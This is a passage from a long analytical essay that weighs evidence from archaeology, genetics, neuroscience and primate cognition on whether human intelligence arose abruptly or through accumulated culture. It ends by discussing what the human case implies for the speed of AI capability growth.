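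Genetic evidence also counts against a crucial mutation 50,000 years ago. Geneticists estimate that the ancestors of some southern African peoples began to separate from everyone else's more than 200,000 years ago. All living peoples can learn languages, make art and do mathematics, so the mutation would have had to spread between populations that were already partly separate. That's possible, since they continued to mix, but a simpler explanation is that their common ancestors already had the ability. One candidate for Klein's mutation, in a gene called FOXP2 that affects speech, became much less plausible in 2007, when geneticists found the same version of the gene in Neanderthals.

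Colagè and d'Errico (2025), in *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission*, cite work by Kelly, Mackie and Kandel, who concluded that symbolic objects did become more common after 45,000 years ago, and that the rise doesn't just reflect the decay of older objects. But making more ornaments doesn't imply that people could think better. Colagè and d'Errico also point out that some present-day African foragers, who have modern minds, make few symbolic objects that would last.

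Colagè and d'Errico considered how hominins would have had to teach each of 103 cultural traits from the last 3.3 million years. They think that hominins could explain things deliberately, perhaps with gestures and some speech, by at least 600,000 years ago. They put a turning point for modern language between 200,000 and 100,000 years ago. Their judgements about what teaching a lost skill would have required are uncertain, but their dates spread the change over several hundred thousand years.

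So Yudkowsky's example isn't evidence that brains suddenly improved. The change in Europe came largely from the arrival of people whose skills had a long history elsewhere. Someone who studied only the archaeology of North America would likewise conclude that metal ploughs and printed books had appeared suddenly around 1600.

### How different is human DNA?

Yudkowsky wrote that we share 95% of our DNA with chimpanzees. Other writers say 99%, and some recent ones say about 85%. All three figures can be right because the writers count different things.

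The percentage difference between two texts depends on how we count added text. Suppose two copies of a text have about 1,000 letters each, but twelve letters differ and one copy has an extra sentence of 40 letters. The difference is 1.2% if we compare only the parts that line up, about 5% if we also count every letter of the extra sentence, and 1.3% if we count that sentence as a single change.

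| What the researchers counted | Difference between humans and chimpanzees |
|---|---|
| Single letters in the parts that line up (Chimpanzee Sequencing and Analysis Consortium, 2005) | 1.2% |
| Single letters plus inserted or missing stretches, in a small sample (Roy Britten, 2002) | About 5% |
| Single letters plus everything that doesn't line up one to one, in complete genomes (Yoo and colleagues, 2025) | About 14 to 15% |

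The earlier studies had to leave out long stretches of repetitive DNA, which the technology of the time couldn't read reliably. In *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (2025), DongAhn Yoo and colleagues published nearly gapless genomes of six ape species, including the chimpanzee. The difference in single letters was still only about 1.5%. But at least another 12.5% of the genome had no simple one-to-one match in the other species, often because one had extra copies of a sequence or a different arrangement of it. Chimpanzee chromosomes, for example, have large blocks of repeated DNA near their ends that human chromosomes lack.

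None of these percentages, including the new figure from 2025, measures how differently humans and chimpanzees think. Much of this repetitive DNA probably does very little, whereas changing a single letter of DNA can have a large effect. One such change causes achondroplasia, the most common form of dwarfism.

Aylwyn Scally and colleagues, who published the gorilla genome in 2012, reported that chimpanzee DNA differs from human DNA by about 1.4% and from gorilla DNA by about 1.8% in the stretches that can be aligned. If these percentages measured mental distance, a chimpanzee's mind would be more like a human's than like a gorilla's.

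The single-letter difference is a rough measure of the time since humans and chimpanzees split, because mutations accumulate at a fairly steady rate whether or not they affect the brain. The two species differ by about 35 million single letters, which their lineages acquired over a combined total of about 13 million years, at a rate of fewer than three a year. The small percentage shows that the split was recent by evolutionary standards. It doesn't show whether the changes that affected intelligence were few or many, or whether they occurred close together in time.

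### When did humans start to change the world?

Of these measures, population changed the most abruptly. Nobody knows how many people lived before farming, but a common rough estimate is four million at the end of the last ice age, about 12,000 years ago. Estimates for later periods are better, though still rough until the last few centuries.

| Period | Growth in population | Average doubling time |
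|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC to AD 1 | 4 million to 230 million | 1,700 years |
| AD 1 to 1800 | 230 million to 1 billion | 850 years |
| 1800 to 2022 | 1 billion to 8 billion | 74 years |

For comparison, suppose that there were 100,000 members of our species 300,000 years ago. To reach four million by the end of the ice age, the population would have had to double only about once every 54,000 years. The starting figure is little more than a guess, but any plausible number gives very slow growth. The curve bends with farming and again with industry. (Hanson describes economic history as a series of exponential growth modes with similar breaks.)

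The effect on other species began earlier. Many of Australia's largest animals disappeared around 45,000 years ago, after people arrived, and many of those in the Americas disappeared between about 13,000 and 11,000 years ago. Researchers still disagree about how much hunting and climate each contributed. The present scale of human influence is much more recent. In *The biomass distribution on Earth* (2018), Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo estimated that humans and their livestock make up about 96% of the mass of all mammals.

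These are enormous breaks from the past, and they support Yudkowsky's claim that humans can do vastly more than chimpanzees. But brains were no longer growing when people took up farming or built the first steam engines, so a population chart can't show when human intelligence arose or whether it arose suddenly.

### One history at several speeds

| Measure | When it changed most | Was it sudden? |
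|---|---|---|
| Brain volume | The last two to three million years | No; growth sped up, but with no single large jump |
| Steps in making stone tools | After about 600,000 years ago | Compared with the previous trend, yes, but it took hundreds of thousands of years |
| Art, ornaments and other "modern" behaviour | About 300,000 to 40,000 years ago | In Europe, yes; in Africa, it was scattered and uneven |
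| DNA | Since the split from chimpanzees | No; differences accumulated fairly steadily, but they don't measure ability |
| Population | The last 12,000 years, and above all the last 200 | Yes |
| Effect on other species | The last 50,000 years, and above all the last few centuries | Yes |

These verdicts can all be true of the same history, because steady improvement in one thing can produce much less steady improvement in another. Suppose a toolmaker has to complete every step in a sequence without a serious mistake. If the chance of getting each step right is 80%, attempts at a seven-step tool succeed 21% of the time and attempts at an 18-step tool less than 2% of the time. If practice, teaching or a better brain gradually raises that chance to 95%, the success rates rise to 70% and 40%. The 18-step method goes from nearly useless to worthwhile, although skill at each step has improved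 smoothly and by less than a fifth. An archaeologist would find no 18-step tools from a very long early period and quite a lot from later.

Population can change even more abruptly, because it compounds. If every 100 adults leave 100 adults in the next generation, the population stays the same. If slightly better food means they leave 101, the population grows 54-fold in 400 generations, or about 10,000 years. That is close to the growth in human population between the end of the ice age and AD 1. So a 1% change in survival, which nobody alive at the time would have noticed, can bend the population curve sharply.

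Both calculations show that a jump in tools or population isn't good evidence of a jump in the brain, though neither proves that the underlying ability improved smoothly. Establishing the third step of Yudkowsky's argument, that the gap between humans and chimpanzees opened abruptly, would require a measure of individual ability that covers the whole period, and nobody has one. The closest substitutes, brain volume and the complexity of tools, both changed over hundreds of thousands of years or more.

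Extinction makes the increase in brain size look much more abrupt than it was. If every group in the table of brain volumes, from *Australopithecus afarensis* to us, were still alive, the largest step between neighbours would be about 40%, instead of the roughly fourfold step from chimpanzees to us. We would probably find it hard to say which group was the first to be intelligent.

Some of the species that would fill the gap between chimpanzees and us were alive quite recently. About 100,000 years ago, *Homo sapiens* shared the world with Neanderthals, Denisovans and *Homo floresiensis*, and possibly with the last *Homo erectus* in Java. An observer then would have seen several toolmaking hominins with a wide range of brain sizes, and no obvious reason to single one out. Some of the others may have died out because *Homo sapiens* competed with them for food and territory. If so, our ancestors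 partly created the gap themselves, and even a small advantage over their closest relatives could have been enough to produce it.

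## Was the cause a better brain or accumulated culture?

Yudkowsky treats the gap between humans and chimpanzees as a gap between individual minds. But people get most of what they know from other people. Even a brilliant engineer could not build a jet aircraft alone from ore and crude oil. If the human advantage comes mainly from a shared stock of knowledge, the size of the gap is poor evidence of how much better an individual human brain is, which weakens the fourth step of the argument.

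### Relations between relations

The psychologists Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli have made the most detailed case for a difference in individual minds. In *Darwin's mistake* (2008), they rejected Charles Darwin's view that human and animal minds differ only in degree. They accept that many animals notice relations they can see, such as two objects looking alike, but argue that only humans can reason about how one relation resembles another. For example, preschool children understand that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its kennel, although birds don't look like dogs and nests don't look like kennels.

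Many animals seem to pass tests of the same ability. In one test, an animal shown two identical shapes must choose another identical pair, and one shown two different shapes must choose another mismatched pair. Apes, baboons and even pigeons have passed some version of it. Penn and colleagues think the animals do this by estimating how varied each display is, which doesn't require any idea of sameness.

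In one experiment, two baboons and two people learned to match displays of 16 icons by whether the icons were all alike or all different. When the experimenters cut the sample display to two icons, the people did about as well as before. The baboons still did well when the two icons were alike, but fell to chance when they were different.

Entropy, a standard measure of variety, explains this pattern. Sixteen different icons have an entropy of 4 bits, two different icons have 1 bit, and any number of identical icons has 0 bits. So an animal that judges variety would find it much harder to tell two different icons from two identical ones than to tell sixteen different icons from sixteen identical ones.

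The best evidence against Penn and colleagues' view came from a chimpanzee named Sarah. In a 1981 study, she seemed to understand that a padlock is to a key as a tin can is to a can opener. In later tests with geometric shapes, she was counting how many features changed, so she treated a change of colour and shape as equivalent to a change of size and fill, which most people wouldn't do. Nobody had repeated her success with the padlock by 2008, and she had handled many of the objects before the study.

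Penn and colleagues found the same limit in studies of maps, tools and other animals' thoughts. They thought it unlikely that humans had evolved a separate improvement in each area, and proposed that one change in how brains represent relations produced the improvements in all of them. This is the closest idea in psychology to Yudkowsky's threshold, though they also wrote that evolution has no unbridgeable gaps.

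The article appeared with replies from other researchers, which a blog summary, *Discontinuity between human and nonhuman minds?* (2008), described as mainly "vigorous opposition". One reply, *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies* (2008), attributed the apparent break to the extinction of our closest relatives and called the one-trait conclusion premature. Wasserman (2008), in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, suggested that animals might do better if they had the early experiences that prepare children for relational thought.

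Later experiments have also narrowed the gap. According to *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition*, chimpanzees look towards the place where a person will mistakenly search for an object, even when the chimpanzees know the object is gone. This suggests that they have some grasp of false beliefs, which Penn and colleagues had said no nonhuman animal has. Their grasp may still be much weaker than a person's.

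More generally, showing that an animal *could* have used a simple trick doesn't show that it did. But the baboon and Sarah experiments provide stronger evidence, because the animals made the particular mistakes that the trick would produce.

### Apes in human homes

If culture explains the whole difference, an ape that grows up among people should become much more like them. Several families and laboratories have tried this. Keith and Catherine Hayes raised a chimpanzee named Viki at home from 1947, and after years of training she could say about four words. Apes have poor control over their voices, so later projects taught them hand signs or symbols on a keyboard.

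Kanzi, a bonobo, did much better. He learned his first symbols as an infant by watching his mother's lessons, and he also learned to strike sharp flakes from stones. In a test of 660 spoken requests, many of them so odd that he was unlikely to have heard them before, he responded correctly to about 72%, compared with 66% for a two-year-old girl. But his own messages stayed very short, whereas children of the girl's age soon speak in full sentences.

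Penn and colleagues concluded from 35 years of such projects that no animal had clearly mastered grammar. They also found no evidence that animals with symbol training reasoned better about analogies or hidden causes than animals without it. (Wild apes may have more of the ingredients of language than they allowed. In 2025 Mélissa Berthet and colleagues reported that bonobos combine calls so that one call modifies the meaning of another.)

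So human culture isn't enough to produce a human mind, and something about the ape's brain must matter. Penn and colleagues also argued that language isn't the only thing that matters. They described a man whose brain damage left him unable to produce or understand sentences. He had lost words such as "belief" and "want", but he still managed his family's finances and passed tests of reasoning about causes and other people's thoughts.

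The case doesn't show that he could have learned to think this way without language, since he had spoken normally for most of his life. Deaf children whose hearing parents don't sign are a better test. Some of them invent gestures with their own structure without being taught a language. They still grow up among people who feed them, play with them and show them how things work, so they have culture but no shared language. Lupyan (2008), in *Taking symbols for granted*, accepted that animals can't reason about relations as people do, but asked whether external symbols, such as words, might explain the difference.

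### More neurons or a different design?

Anatomists disagree about whether the human brain has an unusual design or is simply a large primate brain. Much of the dispute concerns the prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead important for planning and self-control. Yudkowsky assumed in his 2008 post that it had grown out of proportion in humans. *The prefrontal cortex*, a review, gives older measurements that support him. In these, the area covers up to 29% of the surface of the cortex (the brain's folded outer layer) in humans, compared with 17% in chimpanzees and 11.5% in rhesus monkeys. A more recent estimate is that it takes up 1.2 to 1.7 times as large a share of the brain in humans as in chimpanzees.

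The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel prefers to compare brains by counting neurons. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* reports that, by her count, the human brain has about the proportions expected of a primate with so many neurons. Only the total is remarkable, at about 86 billion according to *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?*, compared with an estimated 28 billion for chimpanzees and 33 billion for gorillas.

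Some larger animals have more neurons than we do, but mostly outside the cortex. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, but 97.5% were in the cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement. The elephant's cortex had only 5.6 billion, about a third as many as a human's.

Whales are harder to fit into this account. In 2014 Heidi Mortensen and colleagues estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its cortex, more than twice the human number. They used a different counting method, which might account for some of the difference. But unless they were badly wrong, having the most cortical neurons isn't enough to build rockets, or even hand axes. (Flippers don't help.)

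The neuron counts don't settle the prefrontal dispute either, because researchers draw the boundary of the area in different places. *The human cerebral cortex is neither one nor many* counts only the cortex in front of the main bundle of fibres that joins the brain's two halves. This part has 7.6% of the cortex's neurons, and a similar region in mice has about 8%. *The uniqueness of the human brain* also includes neighbouring areas that prepare movements. On this wider definition, the prefrontal cortex has 85% of the neurons in the frontal lobe, which has 34% of those in the cortex. The prefrontal share is therefore about 29%, almost four times the other figure.

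The dispute over proportions also matters less than it seems, because both sides agree that the prefrontal cortex grew. A human brain is more than three times as large as a chimpanzee's, so the human prefrontal cortex would be more than three times as large even if it took up the same share of the brain. If its share is 1.2 to 1.7 times as large, the human prefrontal cortex is about four to six times as large as a chimpanzee's.

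If Herculano-Houzel is right that evolution mostly added neurons to an existing design, then either three times as many neurons make an individual vastly more capable, or much of the human advantage comes from somewhere else. Neuron counts can't show which is true, or rule out important changes in wiring. *The uniqueness of the human brain* cites a comparison in which Broca's area, which is important for speech, is six times as large in humans as in chimpanzees, while the main visual area is about the same size.

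Part of the biological difference may itself have depended on culture. Brains use a lot of energy, and Herculano-Houzel has argued that apes can't eat enough raw food in a day to support many more neurons than they have. She thinks our ancestors escaped this limit by learning to cook, a skill people pick up from one another.

### Knowledge that nobody could invent alone

Hanson answered in *Debating Yudkowsky* that culture brings only minor benefits until it has "enough" support. Chimpanzees have traditions too, but he argued that language made human culture more precise and easier to carry from place to place, and that free hands and wider ranges gave humans more use for culture. Chimpanzees didn't share in the gains because they could neither copy humans well nor be of much use to them.

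Hanson also argued from population growth. Whatever first set humans apart increased the rate at which their population could grow, rather than immediately allowing many more of them to live. The same was true of farming and industry, and he thought the common factor was better ways to spread innovations. If so, any change in the human brain must have helped mainly with spreading ideas.

Hanson didn't say how much support is enough, so his threshold is no easier to test than Yudkowsky's. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives a fuller account in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). He argues that humans without their cultural knowledge aren't much more intelligent than apes.

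Some of his examples are explorers who died where local people lived comfortably. In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of supplies at Cooper Creek in central Australia. They tried to live on nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people made into flour. Raw nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and the traditional preparation limits the harm. The explorers copied only part of the method, ate large amounts, and grew steadily weaker until both died.

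Henrich's best example for this question is the Polar Inuit of northern Greenland. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of their most knowledgeable members, and the survivors could no longer make kayaks or bows and arrows. They went without these tools for about forty years, until other Inuit arrived and showed them how to make them. Their brains hadn't changed when they lost these skills or when they got them back.

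This is good evidence that technology depends on more than intelligence, but it doesn't show that individual humans and apes are about equally intelligent. The Polar Inuit still hunted, sewed fitted clothing and built sledges, which all take great skill. They could also learn to build kayaks when someone showed them how.

Henrich thinks accumulated culture changed human brains in the long run. Once useful knowledge has built up, individuals who learn well have more surviving children. Their descendants have better brains for learning, so they can preserve more knowledge and add to it, which makes learning even more valuable. This loop could explain why hominin brains grew faster in the last two or three million years than before.

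Other loops could explain it too. *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner* names two main candidates, cultural learning and an arms race in which individuals try to outwit one another. Orangutans provide some indirect evidence for cultural learning. Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, compared two species kept in similar zoo conditions. Sumatran orangutans, which are more sociable in the wild and so have more chances to learn from others, solved problems better than the more solitary Bornean species. But two species can differ for many reasons, so this comparison is only suggestive.

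Henrich also has to explain how the loop began. A large brain uses a lot of energy, so it is an advantage only when there is plenty of useful knowledge to learn. But there won't be plenty of useful knowledge until someone has a brain that can invent and remember it. He suggests that our ancestors got past this problem after they came down from the trees. Their hands were free, they could find tools that others had dropped, and predators forced them to live in larger groups. Lasting bonds between parents then gave children more relatives to learn from and more people to feed them while they learned. Henrich calls this story speculative.

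### Toddlers against apes

Herrmann, Call and colleagues tested the cultural explanation more directly in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007). They gave the same 16 kinds of task to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children should have done better at everything if humans are simply more intelligent, but mainly at social tasks if humans have a special talent for learning from others.

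| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical tasks, overall** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Space, such as tracking a hidden reward | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causes and tools | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| **Social tasks, overall** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Learning a solution by watching | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Understanding gaze and intentions | 65% | 40% | 36% |

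The children and chimpanzees did equally well on physical tasks, but the children got about twice as many social tasks right. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved special social skills, which children use to learn other skills and knowledge from their culture.

The tie on physical tasks depends on one of the four tasks about causes, in which the subject had to use a stick to reach a reward. Each subject had a single attempt, and 74% of the chimpanzees succeeded but only 23% of the children. The children did better on the other three, which involved working out where a reward was or which tool would work. Without the stick task, the children would average 80% on causes, against 63% for the chimpanzees, and would lead by about 73% to 67% on physical tasks overall.

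Herrmann and colleagues noticed this pattern and accepted that the distinctively human ability might be understanding hidden causes in general, with other people's thoughts as a special case. Penn and colleagues proposed something similar a year later.

The social result also depends heavily on the social-learning task, which accounts for about two-thirds of the difference in overall social scores. In each of its three trials, the subject watched someone solve a simple but not obvious problem and then tried it. Without this task, the children's lead would shrink from 38 percentage points to 20. The demonstrators were also human, although Herrmann and colleagues report that earlier studies with the same social tasks hadn't found that this made a significant difference.

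The physical tasks also may not detect differences in intelligence at all. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the tests to 18 macaques and baboons, whose brains are much smaller than a chimpanzee's. The monkeys' results were largely comparable to the apes'. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports something similar for birds. If a macaque can score about as well as a chimpanzee on this battery, a tie between a chimpanzee and a child doesn't show that their general abilities are equal.

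Age also matters, because the study compared toddlers with chimpanzees that were ten years old on average and had finished most of their development. A twelve-year-old child would easily beat the chimpanzees at most of the physical tasks. According to the cultural explanation, children improve with age because they learn from others, but part of the improvement could come from their brains continuing to mature.

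### How better copying could create a threshold

Hanson's idea of "enough" support becomes clearer with some arithmetic. Suppose one person invents a skill and teaches it to one other, who teaches it to another, and so on. Each learner copies it correctly with probability p. The chain ends at the first mistake, and on average the number of people who have the skill, including the inventor, is

1/(1 − p)

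If p is 0.90, the skill lasts for 10 people. Raising p to 0.95 doubles that to 20 people, and raising it to 0.99 makes it 100. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, an essay on the human case, uses the increase from 0.90 to 0.95 to suggest that culture could become much more useful quite abruptly as a species makes fewer mistakes.

Doubling the length of the chain isn't a threshold in itself, but it can cross one if people also improve the skill. Suppose each person who has the skill has a 1 in 15 chance of improving it, and each improved version starts a new chain. At 90%, each version leads to an average of 10/15, or 0.67, further versions, so an invention produces an average of three versions, counting the original, before they all disappear. At 95%, each version leads to an average of 20/15, or 1.33, and the number of versions can keep growing. This average plays the same role as k in Fermi's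 uranium pile, and it reaches the turning point of 1 at about 93%.

In practice, several people in each generation try to learn a skill. If five children try to learn it from adults who know it, and each child has a 50% chance of success, all five fail on average once in 32 generations. If the chance rises to 60%, they all fail about once in 98 generations. With ten children at the original 50%, the skill would last about a thousand generations on average. A larger group can therefore keep a skill for longer even if its members are no better at learning.

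Lewis and Laland (2012) used a simulation in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture* to study what happens when skills can also combine. Earlier work by Magnus Enquist and colleagues had found that a skill's lifetime rises exponentially with the accuracy of copying, so Lewis and Laland represented better copying as a lower rate of loss.

Lewis and Laland simulated a group that starts with two of ten possible basic skills. At each of 5,000 steps, the group invents another basic skill, combines two skills into a new one, modifies a skill or loses one. More useful skills are less likely to be lost. The researchers varied the probability of each event and measured how many skills the group ended up with and how complex those skills were.

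The rate at which skills were lost mattered most. Small reductions in it could turn a stagnant culture into one that kept building up. Combining and modifying skills mattered less, and inventing new basic skills hardly mattered. So a species might be able to develop a complex culture by forgetting less, without becoming more inventive.

Part of this result comes from how the simulation works. In the main version, exactly one event happens at each step, so any event that isn't a loss is a gain. The group can't build up much if 60% of events are losses, but if 40% are, about 3,000 gains and 2,000 losses leave it with about 1,000 skills (ignoring some limits on which skills can combine). We would expect a sharp change near 50% whatever the skills were. Lewis and Laland also let the rates vary independently and got broadly similar results, which is reassuring. But the simulation doesn't represent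 individuals or group size, and we can't use it to infer how accurately any hominin copied.

*The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, a paper Henrich co-wrote, also simulates the evolution of brains. When most individuals already learn from others, large brains and social learning evolve under many conditions once copying is more than 85% accurate. When most individuals start by learning alone, which is more realistic, copying must be nearly 100% accurate. Henrich and his colleagues say they may have exaggerated this effect by making the model unfavourable to social learning. The result still illustrates the startup problem well, because a species could be quite close to cumulative culture and gain nothing by moving towards it.

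*The evolution of high-fidelity social learning* (2020) describes another model that could explain why so many animals copy each other but so few build on what they copy. Rough copying can evolve when learning on one's own has significant drawbacks, and it works best for simple skills and easy problems. The conditions that favour accurate copying may be rarer.

But accurate transmission doesn't require exact imitation. Truskanov and Prat argue in *Cultural transmission in an ever-changing world* that a learner who combines copying with trial and error may preserve a skill better, because they can adjust it when conditions change. A child who copied an adult's every movement in cracking a nut would fail with a nut of a different size.

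Laboratory experiments with people support the general picture. Volunteers make something like a paper aeroplane or a basket, and the next volunteers learn from them. According to *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, improvements are more likely to accumulate when people can teach or talk, and when groups are larger or partly connected. Successive volunteers can also improve a design without understanding why it works. But all the volunteers have human brains, so the experiments can't show how much of the improvement depends on having one.

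### Other animals' cultures

Two studies from 2024 are strong evidence that some other animals can learn from others what they couldn't have worked out alone, an ability many researchers used to think only humans had. In *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues gave 66 chimpanzees in Zambia a machine that released peanuts. To work it, a chimpanzee had to pick up a ball, hold open a drawer, put the ball in and close the drawer. None of them managed this in three months. The researchers then taught one chimpanzee in each of the two groups, and 14 others learned it during the next three months.

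Alice Bridges and colleagues did something similar with insects in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*. A bee had to push a blue tab aside and then push a red tab to reach sugar water. Bees without a demonstrator never solved it, even after many days. The researchers could train demonstrators only by adding a temporary reward after the first step. Some other bees then learned both steps from the demonstrators without that extra reward.

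A bumblebee has around a million neurons, so an animal doesn't need a large brain to copy something it couldn't invent. But people designed both puzzles and taught the first solution. Neither experiment shows animals adding a third step of their own and passing it on.

In a few cases, animals do improve on what they learn. In one experiment, homing pigeons flew in pairs, and the experimenters repeatedly replaced the more experienced bird with a new one. The pairs' routes became more direct over successive replacements. *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators* finds that very simple simulated navigators improve their routes in much the same way, without sophisticated communication or thought. In *Cultural evolution of systematically structured behaviour in a non-human primate*, baboons copied patterns on a screen, and each baboon's attempts became the patterns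 for the next baboon to copy. The patterns gradually became more orderly and easier to copy.

In *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative* (2024), Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman argue that animal cultures and some other forms of inheritance can also accumulate changes, but eventually run into limits. Human culture has no obvious limit, because people can imagine and communicate an endless range of possibilities. The pigeons fit this pattern well, since their routes can't become shorter than a straight line.

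If Morgan and Feldman are right, explaining how humans came to copy more accurately isn't enough, because a perfect copier with a narrow range of ideas would preserve them but never build a steam engine. They suggest that the difference lies partly in our ability to plan long sequences of actions with goals inside other goals, such as fetching water to make tea for a guest. This sounds more like Penn's relational reasoning than Hanson's better copying, so it moves some of the explanation back to the individual brain.

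### Didn't culture need a better brain first?

An obvious reply to Hanson and Henrich is that chimpanzees also live in groups and watch one another, but haven't built up anything like human culture. Something in our ancestors must have been different before culture could take off. The apes in human homes support this reply, since they could absorb only a little of the rich culture people offered them.

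Part of the reply is plainly right, and the better cultural accounts already include it. Herrmann and colleagues propose that humans *evolved* special social skills. *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about* discusses a similar idea called natural pedagogy, which holds that people have inherited a tendency to signal that they are teaching, and children have inherited a tendency to be attentive when they do.

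Not all improvements in copying need a change in the brain. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* lists some that were probably partly genetic, such as following another person's attention and using complex language. Later ones were cultural, including simpler methods that are easier to learn, deliberate teaching and compulsory schools. So a genetic change might have been necessary to start the process, and cultural changes then improved how culture was passed on.

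The essay *Continuing the takeoffs debate* considers why other species never started accumulating culture. It gives a 40% chance that advanced cultural skills are little use to animals with weaker general and social abilities, and a 45% chance that they would be useful but natural selection didn't directly favour them. Language, for example, is no use to the first individual who can speak if nobody else understands. The essay gives the remaining 15% to the possibility that these skills are too complex for such animals to evolve. It calls these figures very rough, but they show that a cultural explanation can take several forms.

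Comparing brains and cultures separately makes the disagreement easier to see:

| | Among people, with human culture | Without human culture |
|---|---|---|
| Human brain | Full language, science and technology | Almost no evidence; even deaf children who invent their own signs grow up among people |
| Ape brain | Some words and symbols, but no clear mastery of grammar | Simple tools and local traditions |

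Culture makes only a modest difference to what an ape can do, but probably an enormous difference to what a human can do. If that's right, some change in the brain was necessary, but most of the progress from stone flakes to spacecraft came from knowledge that built up afterwards. The difference in technology therefore greatly overstates how much better an individual human brain is than an ape's.

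Both explanations leave room for a threshold. If Penn and colleagues are right, it lies in the individual. A brain that becomes just good enough at relating ideas could gain new abilities in many areas within one lifetime. If Hanson and Henrich are right, it lies in the group, where slightly better copying or a few more learners could allow knowledge to accumulate. Nobody would notice a sudden change in any individual, and the results would take many generations to appear. (These two kinds of threshold have quite different implications for AI.)

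The most useful evidence would come from children raised without culture, the empty part of the table, but nobody can ethically run that experiment. The psychologists Michael Tomasello and Hannes Rakoczy guessed that a child who grew up alone on a desert island would have mental skills not very different from an ape's. Henrich would probably agree, but Penn and colleagues would expect the child to still see analogies that no ape can.

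Experiments with apes could help answer this question. Penn and colleagues discuss one in which chimpanzees saw someone hide a toy can of drink in a scale model of an enclosure, then looked for the real can in the enclosure. When all the hiding places looked the same, only two of seven chimpanzees did better than chance. Because the hiding places never moved, these two might have memorised which place in the model matched which place in the enclosure. If chimpanzees still succeeded when the hiding places moved on every trial, that would rule out one of the supposed limits on their reasoning.

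An experiment in which a skill is copied along a long chain of apes would test the copying explanation. Experimenters could use patient demonstrators and simple steps to make copying about 95% accurate, then check whether the apes improved the skill over many rounds. If they did, poor copying had probably held them back. If they preserved the skill perfectly but never improved it, Morgan and Feldman's explanation would be more plausible, as would the idea that individual human brains differ in a more general way.

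Genetics might eventually help too. Researchers know of many genes that changed in the human lineage, but they seldom know how those changes affect thinking. If most of the important changes affected attention to other people and the control of speech, that would favour the cultural account, whereas effects on memory and reasoning in general would favour Yudkowsky's.

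## Does the human case carry over to machines built by engineers?

Even if a small change in the brain did make our ancestors vastly more capable, AI might not improve in the same way. In his February 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds", Paul Christiano argued that natural selection wasn't selecting for the abilities that make humans so powerful, whereas engineers are. The AI researcher Richard Ngo quoted this argument at length and then criticised it in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020).

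A chimpanzee's survival depends very little on designing technology, doing science or accumulating culture. Christiano inferred that simple changes could make chimpanzees much better at these things, and that such changes might have gone unselected for millions of years. Natural selection doesn't favor a trait because it will help an animal's distant descendants. It also acts mainly on individuals, who gain much less from passing on knowledge than their group does. But when a species' way of life changes, an ability that was nearly useless can become useful, and selection for it can begin quite suddenly.

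AI developers want useful systems from the start, so they should make each helpful change soon after they find it. Christiano therefore expected the usefulness of AI to rise fairly smoothly. He accepted that a technology's features often change quickly when nobody is trying to improve them.

Suppose ten different changes to a brain would each double an animal's ability with technology but use slightly more energy. None of them would spread while technology didn't affect survival. Once it did, all ten might spread in a short time, and ability would rise 1,024-fold after a very long flat period. Engineers who discovered the same ten changes at a steady pace would see ten separate doublings.

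But this assumes that each change helps by itself. If the first nine changes do nothing until the tenth is in place, the engineers also see no progress for a long time and then get the whole jump at once. Much of the disagreement between Christiano and Yudkowsky is about which case general intelligence resembles.

Christiano's "slow" takeoff is slow only compared with a fast one. He defined it as the world economy doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling requires average growth of about 19% a year, several times the usual 3 or 4%. *What role should evolutionary analogies play in understanding AI takeoff speeds?* points out that a small departure from an economic trend could easily be noise, but growth of 19% would be too large to mistake for it.

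### Could engineers overlook something simple?

Ngo broke Christiano's argument into two questions. The first was whether simple changes to chimpanzees or other animals would make them much better at accumulating culture, which Ngo thought 50% likely. The second was whether humans will continually pursue all simple yet powerful changes to their AIs, which he thought 30% likely. Christiano's argument works only if the answer to both is yes, because it assumes that evolution left easy improvements unmade and that engineers will pursue the easy improvements to AI.

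If the answers are independent, the chance that both are yes is 15%. Ngo didn't multiply the two probabilities, and he said the questions were very hard to make precise. The 15% also isn't the chance of a smooth takeoff, because a no to the second question doesn't always lead to a late jump. If engineers overlook a single powerful change, the answer to that question is no, but a late jump follows only if they find the change when AI is otherwise advanced.

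The first question might not be the right one. A commenter on Ngo's essay replied that such changes to chimpanzees must exist, because humans evolved somehow. Another commenter thought Ngo was too quick to make the argument depend on these changes.

Ngo's three explanations of why other animals lack advanced culture also have different implications for AI. Ngo considers the most likely explanation, at 45%, to be that natural selection didn't directly favour cultural skills, which supports Christiano's view. In the other two, these skills depend on strong general and social abilities. Either would suggest that an AI could gain an important skill quite suddenly once it had the abilities that skill depends on, however hard its developers had been working on it before. Ngo considers these two explanations together slightly more likely than the first.

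Ngo also doubted that researchers reliably notice simple improvements. Many AI researchers dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book about their limits, in 1969. Ngo suspected that no one who had seen only chimpanzees would have predicted huge benefits from cultural learning. AI researchers have humans to imitate, but he thought they had made little progress in explaining why human intelligence works.

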